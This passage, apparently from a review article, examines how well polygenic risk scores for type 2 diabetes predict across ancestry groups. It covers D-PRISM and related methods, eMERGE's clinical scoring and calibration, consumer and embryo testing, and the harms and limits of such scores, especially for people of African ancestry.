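The multi-ancestry scores are a large improvement on the same-ancestry scores. In people of African ancestry, the rise from 1.38 to 1.73 corresponds to an increase in the AUC of the score alone from about 0.59 to 0.65. But the European score had already reached 1.75 in this group. The abstract's claim that multi-ancestry scores had larger effects than single-ancestry scores in all groups therefore holds only for the comparison with same-ancestry scores.

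However, odds ratios per SD can be misleading in groups of mixed ancestry. Their scores vary partly because people differ in how much of their ancestry comes from each continent, and the principal components in the model already capture those differences. If they accounted for half the variance of the European score in Admixed Americans, an odds ratio of 3.07 per SD would fall to about 2.2 per SD of the remaining variation. This effect could hide a modest advantage of the multi-ancestry score, but it is unlikely to hide a large one in people of African ancestry. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues do report that the multi-ancestry score generally predicted better by AUC.

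The researchers conclude that a score from another ancestry's GWAS predicts better than one from a matched GWAS only when the other GWAS is far larger. In people of African ancestry, the European score predicted better than the African score, and the European GWAS was about 12 times the size of the African one. The European GWAS was less than four times the size of the East Asian one, and the East Asian score predicted better in East Asians.

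### The gap that remains

Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues made the fullest comparison of methods, using data from All of Us. They tested their scores against 55 published scores, two scores made from pooled results, and a short score containing only the 1,289 significant variants from the 2024 study by the Type 2 Diabetes Global Genomics Initiative. The table gives the incremental AUC over age, sex and principal components.

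| Score | African | Admixed American | East Asian | European | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 55 published scores | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.068 |
| 1,289 significant variants | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| D-PRISM results pooled, then PRS-CS | 0.038 | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.060 |
| Larger 2024 GWAS pooled, then PRS-CS | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.128 | 0.068 |
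| D-PRISM multi-ancestry score | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.143 | 0.061 |

The multi-ancestry score added 0.143 to the AUC in people of European ancestry and 0.041 in people of African ancestry. The African-ancestry gain was 29% of the European-ancestry gain, up from 24% with the best published scores. The absolute gap between the two gains grew from 0.094 to 0.102, because the new score improved prediction more in people of European ancestry.

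In people of African ancestry, the choice of method made almost no difference. A score using only the 1,289 significant variants did nearly as well as scores with far more variants, whereas in Europeans the extra variants raised the gain from 0.090 to 0.143. This is probably because the weights of the weaker variants come mostly from European data and depend on European linkage disequilibrium, so they carry little information about risk in people of African ancestry.

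PRS-CSx did significantly better than the pooled D-PRISM score in the Admixed American, East Asian and European groups, but the pooled score used the standard European panel and PRS-CSx used the new ones. Taylor and colleagues compared the two variant sets and found that the larger one alone raised the incremental AUC of a PRS-CS score from 0.033 to 0.041. The panels could therefore explain much of the advantage that Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues attribute to modelling the ancestries jointly. In *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction*, Oselu, Isewon and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers separate the effect of more data from the effect of a better method.

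The preprint and Mass General Research Institute also overstate the study's results by describing the new scores as better than all earlier ones in all five groups. In the published paper, the improvement was not significant in East Asians, and the best earlier score did slightly better in South Asians.

The size of the gap between ancestry groups varies from test to test. The multi-ancestry score's incremental AUC for Europeans was highest in All of Us and as low as 0.07 in the other cohorts. Taylor and colleagues tested the same D-PRISM scores in newer All of Us participants, with BMI in the model, and found AUC gains of 0.028 in people of African ancestry and 0.070 in Europeans, so the African gain was 40% of the European one.

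The gap was wider for new cases of diabetes. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues followed 17,920 people for a median of 7.4 years, and 2,074 of them developed diabetes. They compared people in the top third of the multi-ancestry score with those in the bottom third.

| Ancestry | Hazard ratio, top third relative to bottom third (95% confidence interval) | Hazard ratio per SD after adjusting for a clinical score |
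|---|---|---|
| African or African American | 1.76 (1.39–2.23) | 1.28 |
| Admixed American | 3.87 (2.63–5.68) | 1.71 |
| European | 5.26 (4.39–6.29) | 1.81 |

If the scores follow bell curves, the ratios between thirds correspond to about 1.3 per SD in people of African ancestry and 2.1 in Europeans. The figure for African ancestry is much lower than the odds ratio of 1.73 for existing diabetes. This analysis included fewer than 2,000 people of African ancestry, but even the upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 1.44 per SD. Adding the polygenic score to the clinical score raised the C-index from 0.83 to 0.85 in Europeans and from 0.77 to 0.78 in Admixed Americans. The researchers report no improvement in people of African ancestry.

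Among people with diabetes, the scores predicted complications more evenly across ancestry groups. The odds ratio for diabetic eye disease per SD increase in score ranged from 1.28 in people of African ancestry to 1.57 in Admixed Americans. For kidney disease, the lowest odds ratio was 1.25, in Europeans. Results were similar after adjusting for how long people had had diabetes.

### Rare variants and newer methods

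Another approach to improving scores for people of African ancestry is to include rare variants. Taylor and colleagues' rare-variant score, built with CT-SLEB, had an AUC of 0.786 in people of African ancestry in All of Us, compared with 0.784 for the D-PRISM score. This difference could easily be due to chance.

This is notable because the GWAS behind the CT-SLEB score had only about 22,000 participants of African ancestry, a sixth as many as D-PRISM's. Among carriers of selected rare variants with large effects, CT-SLEB did significantly better, with an AUC of 0.775 compared with 0.768. D-PRISM clearly did better in Europeans and Admixed Americans. Better coverage of variants may therefore improve prediction for people of African ancestry as much as the African data that GWAS have added so far. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because CT-SLEB's GWAS included earlier All of Us participants,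 whose records and circumstances resemble those of the people tested.

PRS-CSx may not be the best way to combine ancestries either. Oselu and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark, PGS-hub, in which a multi-ancestry version of LDpred2 predicted better than PRS-CSx in UK Biobank participants of European and African ancestry. The benchmark also found that adding people to the linkage disequilibrium panel improved scores up to about 1,000 people and made little difference beyond about 5,000. If that holds for diabetes, enlarging panels that are already the size of D-PRISM's would improve scores little.

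Other methods don't assume that each person belongs to one ancestry group. *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations* describes one called GAUDI, which weights a variant differently depending on whether the surrounding DNA came from, say, African or European ancestors. But GAUDI needs genetic data on individuals, whereas PRS-CSx needs mainly summary statistics, which are much easier to share. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping five separate groups, although they call such categories suboptimal.

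PRIMED, a consortium that develops polygenic scores for diverse populations, also works on sharing data. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues credit it with helping to develop multi-ancestry methods, and Oselu and colleagues credit it with putting data from many sites into a common format so that researchers can analyse them together.

### Transfer learning for small groups

Transfer learning takes a model fitted to a large source population and adjusts it with data from a small target population. *PTL-PRS* describes one version, TL-PRS, which changes the weights of an existing score in small steps. Suppose a variant's European weight is 0.10 and the estimate from the target data is 0.06. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, the weight is 0.096 after one step and 0.074 after ten. Stopping early keeps the weight from fitting chance patterns in the small sample. To decide when to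 stop, the original software needs individual data from a tuning group, which small populations often lack. The newer package tunes the score on summary statistics instead.

Li, Cai and Duan (2021), in *Targeting Underrepresented Populations in Precision Medicine*, developed a method with three steps and used it to build diabetes scores for people of African ancestry:

1. Fit a model in each source population, such as Europeans.
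2. Use the target group's data to estimate only the differences between its weights and the source weights, with a lasso penalty that sets most differences to zero.
3. Correct the source data for these differences and fit the final model to everyone together.

The second step works because estimating a few differences is easier than estimating a whole model. If 1,000 variants affect the disease and only 20 have different weights in the target group, a small sample may be enough to find those 20. If 600 have different weights, borrowing from the source can give a worse model than using the target data alone, a problem researchers call negative transfer. Li and colleagues' method also lets hospitals contribute by exchanging only summary calculations instead of patients' records.

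Having too few reliable diagnoses can be as serious a problem as having too few participants. *Semi-supervised Triply Robust Inductive Transfer Learning (2022)* describes a diabetes model for African Americans in the Mass General Brigham Biobank, where experts had reviewed only a few patients' records. The researchers added data from European participants and from African Americans without reviewed records, using counts of diabetes codes as an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis. Their model was the most accurate of those compared. However, little earlier evidence linked the strongest variant they found in Europeans to diabetes, so the model's weights for individual variants may be unreliable.

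Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation Targeting Heterogeneous and Imbalanced Subgroups*, go further and allow for a target cohort with no confirmed diagnoses. Their method fits one model to the smaller group alone and another that borrows from the larger group. It then averages the two, giving more weight to whichever is closer to an independent estimate, which protects against negative transfer. They apply the method to genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. It assumes that people in the same group with the same genes and records have the same chance of diabetes in the source and target cohorts, which might not hold if doctors change how they use diagnosis codes.

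None of these diabetes studies compared its method with the D-PRISM scores, so they do not establish that transfer learning would improve on them.

### Whom to recruit next

Collecting new data is more expensive than developing a new method, so it matters whom a biobank recruits. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, treat this as a problem of spending a fixed budget. They describe each group's accuracy as a function of the number of people recruited, called a learning curve, and choose the numbers that maximise

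U = Σ aₖ × Mₖ

Here Mₖ is the model's performance in group k and aₖ is the importance given to that group. When the curves are unknown, the researchers use a greedy rule. They estimate how much each group's curve is still rising and allocate the next part of the budget to the group where it should raise U most.

Suppose spending $1 million on recruiting more Europeans would raise the incremental AUC in Europeans by 0.0001, while spending it on recruiting people of African ancestry would raise the incremental AUC in that group by 0.001. If the model will serve ten times as many Europeans and every person counts equally, the two options are worth the same. Recruiting people of African ancestry would be the better option if we gave extra weight to the group that earlier research neglected, or if a higher base rate of diabetes made prediction more useful in that group.

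Cai and colleagues compared four rules for choosing whom to recruit, using simulated genomes, an invented disease and a limit of 5,000 pairs of cases and controls. The greedy rule came close to the best possible result. Recruiting equal numbers from each group and recruiting in proportion to the US population gave very different results. The worst rule recruited from whichever group currently had the least accurate predictions. In this simulation that was always the European group, whose accuracy rose slowly, so the rule recruited all the remaining pairs from that group for almost no gain. The simulation's parameters produced this pattern, and the researchers warn that it does not represent real diseases.

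*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier (2025)* derives a related rule, in which a group's share of the sample rises with its importance and with how noisy its estimates are. The rule resembles Neyman allocation, a survey research method that makes each group's share proportional to its population share times the standard deviation of its outcome. Under Neyman allocation, a group with 20% of the population and twice the standard deviation of everyone else would get a third of the sample (0.4 / 1.2).

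The greedy rule is guaranteed to find the best allocation only if each additional participant adds less than the one before, and if recruiting one group does not change how quickly the other groups' scores improve. Genetic studies of diabetes can violate both conditions. PRS-CSx uses each group's data to improve the others' scores, and a small GWAS, like the first African one, may detect almost nothing until it passes a certain size. The rule could therefore stop recruiting in Africa just before the data became useful. Cai and colleagues found that the rule still worked well when groups learned from each other, but in all of their experiments the gain from each additional participant shrank steadily.

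### Whether more diverse data will close the gap

The best evidence that it will comes from East Asians. They had about a quarter as many GWAS participants as Europeans, but their same-ancestry score was nearly as strong as the European one, and their multi-ancestry score had a slightly higher odds ratio. Lehmann, Mackintosh and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits*, also found that for some of 15 traits in UK Biobank, a small African ancestry training set gave better predictions in people of African ancestry than a much larger European one. Diabetes does not seem to be such a trait at present sample sizes.

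In D-PRISM, the African GWAS was about 50% larger than the Admixed American and South Asian ones, but its same-ancestry score was weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.38 compared with 1.64 and 1.61. Differences between the test cohorts may contribute. Linkage disequilibrium also spans shorter stretches in African genomes, so a GWAS has more separate signals to estimate and each participant improves the score less.

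By a rough calculation, an African GWAS would need about 390,000 participants for its own score to match the European score's odds ratio of 1.75 per SD, and about 870,000 to reach the 2.31 that Europeans get from theirs. This assumes that the square of the log odds ratio per SD, an approximate measure of how much variation in risk a score explains, rises in proportion to the number of participants. Returns usually diminish as studies grow, which would raise both numbers, while better variant coverage and using data from other ancestries would lower them. Budget cuts at All of Us are slowing recruitment.

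Recruiting more African American participants would not necessarily fill the gap for Africans. D-PRISM tested its African ancestry scores in three American biobanks and UK Biobank, but not in any cohort in Africa.

Some of the loss might remain even with equally large GWAS, since the estimate by Wang, Guo and colleagues allows for causes other than tagging and allele frequency. Research behind the CalPred method, cited by Kleman and colleagues, found that age, sex and income affected the accuracy of polygenic scores about as much as ancestry did. CalPred adjusts the uncertainty around each person's prediction to account for these factors, so a doctor could see when a score is less reliable for a particular patient, even if no better score exists.

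## Clinical use and unequal benefit

Some patients already receive a polygenic score for diabetes from their health system or a company. One of the largest tests of this practice is a study by the Electronic Medical Records and Genomics (eMERGE) Network, a consortium of ten American health systems funded by the NIH. The study gives about 25,000 adults and children a report on their risk of common diseases, then tracks what they and their doctors do in response.

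### How eMERGE chose its diabetes score

eMERGE considered 23 conditions and selected ten for scoring, partly on whether doctors could act on a high score. According to Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues (2024), in *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores*, a score counted as valid if its odds ratio was statistically significant in at least two of four groups: African, Asian, European and Hispanic. The diabetes score passed in all four. This is a low bar, because even a weak score gives a significant result when there are thousands of cases, and the rule does not require similar accuracy across groups.

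Ge, Irvin and colleagues presented the diabetes score in *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk score* (2022), and Guo and colleagues later tested it. African Americans made up only 8,284 (about 6%) of the 127,791 cases in the three GWAS used to build the score, and the rest were European or Japanese. Ge and colleagues averaged the weights for the three populations into one set, so a clinic can score a patient without first assigning them to an ancestry group.

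| People tested | AUC of the score | Odds ratio per SD | Odds ratio for the top 2% relative to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| European (eMERGE) | 0.66 | 1.96 | 4.21 |
| Hispanic (eMERGE) | 0.63 | 2.08 | 6.87 |
| African (eMERGE) | 0.58 | 1.54 | 1.98 |
| Black (four other American cohorts) | 0.57–0.62 | 1.37–1.85 | 2.70–3.37 |
| Taiwanese (three batches) | 0.68–0.70 | 2.01–2.19 | 4.35–4.62 |

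The Hispanic estimate for the top 2% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.11 to 15.15. The score performed better in most of the other Black cohorts than in eMERGE's African ancestry group. Differences in case definitions may explain part of this, since those cohorts could use glucose measurements while eMERGE applied an algorithm to medical records. Combining all five groups of Black participants gives an odds ratio of 2.55 for the top 2%.

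eMERGE classes the top 2% as high risk. In Europeans, the odds ratio was 3.19 for the top 10% and 3.55 for the top 5%, so a stricter cutoff selects people at higher risk but finds fewer of those who have the disease. Ge and colleagues point out that the increase in risk at 2% is similar to that of having a parent or sibling with diabetes. They tested the score only on existing cases and did not examine what it adds to BMI and other clinical factors.

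Laboratory error contributes little to the differences between groups. Lennon and colleagues calculated the diabetes score for 70 DNA samples from both a genotyping array and whole genome sequencing, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.988.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

A single cutoff cannot work on raw scores, because their average and spread differ between ancestries. The top 2% of Europeans begins about 2.05 SDs above the European average. Hanson and colleagues found that African Americans average four SDs higher than Europeans on this score. If the scores were equally spread in both groups, that cutoff would class about 97% of African Americans as high risk.

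To correct this, Ge and colleagues used the 2,504 people in the 1000 Genomes Project as a reference. They fitted one regression that predicts the average score from a person's first five principal components, and a second that predicts the variance:

expected mean = α₀ + α₁PC₁ + … + α₅PC₅

expected variance = β₀ + β₁PC₁ + … + β₅PC₅

adjusted score = (raw score − expected mean) / √(expected variance)

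The following example has only one principal component (PC). The expected mean is 10 + 20 × PC and the expected variance is 4 + 5 × PC.

| Person | PC | Raw score | Expected mean | Expected SD | Adjusted score | Above the cutoff of 2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | No |
| B | 0.2 | 19 | 14 | 2.24 | 2.24 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | 20 | 18 | 2.45 | 0.82 | No |

Person C has the highest raw score but is only slightly above average for someone with similar ancestry. Person B, whose ancestry is between that of the other two, needs no group label. This is an advantage over comparing people with their group's average. Among African Americans, for example, those with more African ancestry would tend to have raw scores above that average and cross the cutoff more often for that reason alone.

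An earlier version of the method adjusted only the mean of the scores. Under that version, if a group's scores had an SD 1.2 times that of the reference group, about 4% of its members would cross a cutoff meant for 2%. If the SD were 0.8 times as large, only 0.5% would. Lennon and colleagues therefore adjusted the variance too. They trained and tested the model on 13,475 All of Us participants so that eMERGE could return results from the start, without waiting to enroll enough participants of its own. Many All of Us participants have mixed ancestry, and the researchers expected the same of eMERGE's participants. The first 2,500 people eMERGE scored were about a third White, a third Black and a quarter Hispanic, and the number with high scores for each disease was largely as expected.

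### What the adjustment leaves unchanged

The adjustment changes who crosses the cutoff but cannot make the score more informative. For people with the same principal components, it subtracts the same number from every score and applies the same divisor, so their order stays the same even if the score ranks them poorly.

The next table applies Ge and colleagues' eMERGE results to 10,000 people in each group. It uses their estimates that 10% of Europeans and 12.5% of people of African ancestry have diagnosed diabetes.

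| | European | African |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| People above the cutoff | 200 | 200 |
| People above the cutoff who have diabetes | 52 (26%) | 42 (21%) |
| People below the cutoff who have diabetes | 948 (9.7%) | 1,208 (12.3%) |

Europeans above the cutoff are 2.7 times as likely to have diabetes as those below it, compared with 1.7 times for people of African ancestry. The gap may be smaller, because in the three larger cohorts of Black Americans outside eMERGE, 26% to 34% of people above the cutoff would have diabetes. Black patients with high scores could therefore be as likely to have diabetes as White patients with high scores, but largely because diabetes is more common among Black patients overall.

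The adjustment also gives each ancestry group the same share of high scores, however common diabetes is in that group. A cutoff based on absolute risk would select a larger share of people from groups where diabetes is more common. Lennon and colleagues acknowledge that an absolute risk for the patient's age would be more useful than a high or not-high result.

Ge and colleagues report that predicted and observed risks agreed well across deciles of the adjusted score. But they checked this in the whole eMERGE sample, which was 79% European, so calibration could still be poor in the smaller ancestry groups.

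Another limitation is that the adjustment treats differences in average scores between ancestries as artefacts. Kleman and colleagues tested this kind of adjustment on a score for skin pigmentation, a highly heritable trait that differs greatly between populations. The adjustment removed all the differences between groups, including the real ones. Average scores, whether raw or adjusted, therefore do not prove whether two groups have the same genetic risk of diabetes.

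### What patients and doctors are told

eMERGE's *Type 2 Diabetes (Adults and Children)*, a page for participants with a high score, gives everyone the same estimate: their genetic risk is "3-7 times higher" than that of a person who is not in the high-risk category. Mayo Clinic's *Type 2 Diabetes*, which covers the same study, gives 2.6 to 6.9 times. These numbers match the lowest and highest of the four group estimates that Lennon and colleagues list: 2.55 for Black participants, from all five sets combined, and 6.87 for Hispanic ones. A Black participant who reads "3-7" has no way of knowing that the best estimate for people like them is below the bottom of the range.

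Both pages also present odds ratios as ratios of risk. At the diabetes rates Ge and colleagues assumed, odds ratios of 2.55 and 6.87 correspond to about 2.1 and 4.0 times the risk. The participants' page gives the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes as 10%. This is too low, because Ge and colleagues use 10% as the share of Europeans who already have a diagnosis, and many younger people will develop the disease later.

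eMERGE tells participants that researchers tested the score in different populations and found it accurate, but does not mention that it works less well in people of African ancestry. It also lists Hispanic people among those whose data helped create the score, although they took part only in the testing. Mayo Clinic is more careful about groups outside the study and states that information for other ancestries is lacking.

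The advice on blood tests is inconsistent too. Mayo Clinic recommends that doctors consider an HbA1c or fasting glucose test for anyone aged 12 or over with a high score. The participants' page suggests testing from age 45, or earlier for overweight people with another risk factor. A slim 30-year-old with a high score could conclude from that page that a test can wait 15 years.

### What eMERGE has found so far

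The published results concern the delivery of risk results to participants. *Return of genome-informed risk-assessment results for common conditions to 23,840 adults* (2026) reports that nearly 35% of participants had a high-risk result for at least one of 11 conditions, most often because of family history or a polygenic score. Staff tried to speak individually to 4,911 people with high genetic or integrated risk. They spoke to 78.5% of the adults and 67.5% of the children, and most of the others could not be reached. Home ownership, good health and education were associated with having the conversation, so the conversations may be missing some of the people with the greatest need. Lack of health insurance was also associated with having the conversation, which is harder to explain.

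The study's main outcome is the number of new health care actions, such as tests and referrals, within six months of the result. According to *Genetic Risk Information Could Improve Disease Prevention* (Birmingham Medical News, July 2026), the study was still tracking whether people follow the advice and receive earlier diagnoses.

Even the final results may be hard to interpret. CenterWatch's *The Electronic Medical Records and GEnomics (eMERGE) Network Genomic Risk Assessment* lists a single treatment group, so there is no randomised control group without the report to show how many participants would have had a glucose test anyway. A missing test in the medical records is also ambiguous. *Current Limitations of Electronic Health Record Systems in Supporting Pragmatic Clinical Trials* explains that researchers need data on doctors' orders to tell whether the doctor never recommended the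 test or the patient did not take it.

### Consumer and embryo tests

Companies sell diabetes scores directly to the public or through doctors. One of them, 23andMe, has built scores from its own customers' DNA and questionnaires. *A Polygenic Score for Type 2 Diabetes Improves Risk Stratification* (Ashenhurst, Sazonova and colleagues, 2022) describes a research version with 11,999 variants, which differed from the score in the company's product at the time. It had an AUC of 0.656 in 1.5 million customers of European descent and 0.635 in about 156,000 Hispanic customers. The GWAS behind the score included Black customers, but the study did not test the score in them.

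Among customers of European descent with diabetes, those with the highest 5% of scores reported being diagnosed at an average age of 45.2, compared with 53.0 for those with the lowest 5%. However, the customers were healthier than Americans in general. Only 3.2% of those of European descent reported type 2 diabetes, less than half the national rate of diagnosed diabetes among White adults.

MyOme, another American company, launched a test in September 2025 that combines a polygenic score with BMI, family history, blood pressure and, if available, glucose or HbA1c. Its product page, *Type 2 Diabetes Integrated Risk*, advertises a score that "accurately stratifies risk across diverse populations". The limitations section of its *Atlas Cardiometabolic Plus T2D Integrated Risk* warns that performance "may be reduced in certain populations", without naming them or giving the size of the reduction.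 The test is for people aged 35 to 70, which excludes the young adults for whom genetic prediction is most useful.

Some fertility companies also score IVF embryos for risk of type 2 diabetes and other diseases, so that parents can choose the embryo with the lowest predicted risk. The possible benefit is limited because siblings' scores have about half the variance of unrelated people's scores. The lowest-scoring of five embryos would therefore be about 0.82 population SDs below the average of the five (1.16 × 0.71).

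The odds ratios from eMERGE imply that choosing that embryo would lower a risk of 10% to about 6% for a European couple, and a risk of 12.5% to about 9% for a couple of African ancestry. The relative reductions are 40% and 27%. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that all five embryos could lead to a birth and that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as between strangers. Researchers will not know how many cases of diabetes such choices prevent until the children reach middle age.

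### Documented and projected harms

Researchers have found that diabetes scores are less accurate in people of African ancestry, but most of the harms this could cause patients are still projections.

One possible harm is missed prevention. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) calculates that eMERGE's diabetes cutoff identifies only 6% of cases. In eMERGE's own data, the cutoff identified 5% of cases among people of European ancestry and 3% among people of African ancestry. A person whom the score misses loses nothing if they still receive the usual blood tests. The harm arises if a doctor postpones a test because of the result, or if a health service spends money on scores that it could have spent on testing.

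A "not high risk" result could falsely reassure patients. It gives them almost no information, since 98% of people receive it and their average risk is nearly the same as everyone's. Diabetes is still more common among Black participants with this result (12.3%) than among European participants overall (10%). eMERGE sends these results by patient portal, email or post, so the people most likely to mistake their result for an all-clear are the least likely to have someone explain it.

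A high score can also cause needless worry. Prasad and colleagues accept that genetic results can make people anxious but argue that good information can counteract this. Results that change with the choice of score are harder to explain. Hingorani cites research on 46 heart disease scores in All of Us, in which the same person could rank near the bottom on one score and near the top on another. If diabetes scores disagree as much, some people will be worried or reassured because of the company they chose.

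Earlier trials give little evidence of either large benefits or serious harm. Ge and colleagues describe one in which overweight patients learned their genetic risk of diabetes, based on 36 variants. Changes in their lifestyle and attendance at a prevention programme were limited. In another study, which returned several kinds of genetic results, doctors ordered additional care of unclear value, the closest these trials come to a documented harm. A heart disease trial had better results, with more people taking statins and lower cholesterol after six months.

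The last risk is that people will read differences in average scores as inborn differences between groups. This mistake seems easy to make with the raw diabetes score, since African Americans have both higher scores and more diabetes. But the score covers only the variants researchers have found, tags them unequally in different populations, and may include environmental differences that the GWAS failed to remove. Kleman and colleagues warn that careless wording about score differences can cause social harm by reinforcing the belief that groups are different by nature.

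In a study of African Americans, 30 diseases were significantly associated with the share of a person's African ancestry. For 28 of them, people with more African ancestry were more likely to have the disease. Genes alone would be unlikely to raise the risk of nearly all these diseases. Racism, poverty and poor access to health care, which are also associated with ancestry, could do so more easily.

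### Whether a blood test makes the score unnecessary

A weak genetic score may do a patient very little harm if a doctor can order an HbA1c test, which is cheap and predicts diabetes better than any polygenic score. The test also detects existing diabetes, which a score cannot do.

Hingorani goes further and argues that polygenic scores have no value in prevention. He judges them by their detection rate, the share of future cases they identify when they wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. A good screening test detects about 80%, while the typical polygenic score detects 11%. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

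detection rate = Φ(ln OR − 1.645)

where OR is the odds ratio per SD. By this formula, Ge and colleagues' score would detect about 17% of cases in Europeans and 11% in people of African ancestry. Even the D-PRISM score, with its odds ratio of 2.36 in Europeans, would detect only 22%. Most people who develop diabetes have fairly ordinary scores, so Hingorani would prefer to spend the money on measures that reach everyone. England is moving in the other direction, with a ten-year health plan that includes polygenic scoring of the population.

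This is a strong argument against replacing a blood test with a score, but a weaker one against using a score to decide who should have a blood test early. A 25-year-old with a high genetic risk will usually have a normal HbA1c, and may not have another test for years. Prasad and colleagues note that people who develop type 2 diabetes young tend to have a more severe form and die earlier. Weight is an unreliable way to identify them, since up to 25% of people with type 2 diabetes in Western countries have a normal BMI, and up to 60% in some East and South-East Asian populations are of normal weight or lean.

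Screening guidelines can miss these people. According to Ashenhurst and colleagues, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends glucose testing for overweight and obese adults aged 35 to 70, and earlier testing for groups with higher rates of diabetes, including Black and Hispanic people. The American Diabetes Association also considers factors such as inactivity and high blood pressure. Neither set of criteria included a polygenic score in 2022, and in 2025 Prasad and colleagues still described screening as based on traditional clinical factors.

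Adding a score to these criteria had a small effect in 23andMe's data. Ashenhurst and colleagues extended the task force's criteria to people aged 35 or over with a normal BMI and a score in the top tenth. The share of people who qualified for testing rose from 79% to 81% among those with diabetes and from 42% to 44% among those without it. In 10,000 customers of European descent, that is about six more cases and roughly 190 more unnecessary tests. The researchers did not lower the starting age, so they could not assess how using a score would affect testing in people under 35.

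As a rough calculation, suppose that 1% of White and 2% of Black people in their late twenties will develop diabetes within ten years, and that the odds ratios for the top 2% of scores are 4.21 and 2.55, respectively. Among 10,000 people in each group, the 200 with high scores would include about eight of the 100 future White cases and ten of the 200 future Black cases, a smaller share. A Black adult without a high score would still have a risk of 1.9%, twice that of a White adult without one. Offering glucose tests to young Black adults regardless of their score would do more to find these cases than waiting for a better score. Fasting glucose would be the safer test for those with sickle cell trait or the *G6PD* variant, because both lower HbA1c.

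Finding young people at high risk helps only if they can lower that risk. *Changes in eating behavior traits and diet in older prediabetic men* reports that three years of group-based lifestyle counselling cut new cases of type 2 diabetes by 52% in a Finnish trial. The trial recruited men with high or low genetic risk, but all of them were overweight and aged 50 to 75, with raised fasting glucose. The result does not show that the programme would help a slim 25-year-old whose only warning sign is a high polygenic score.
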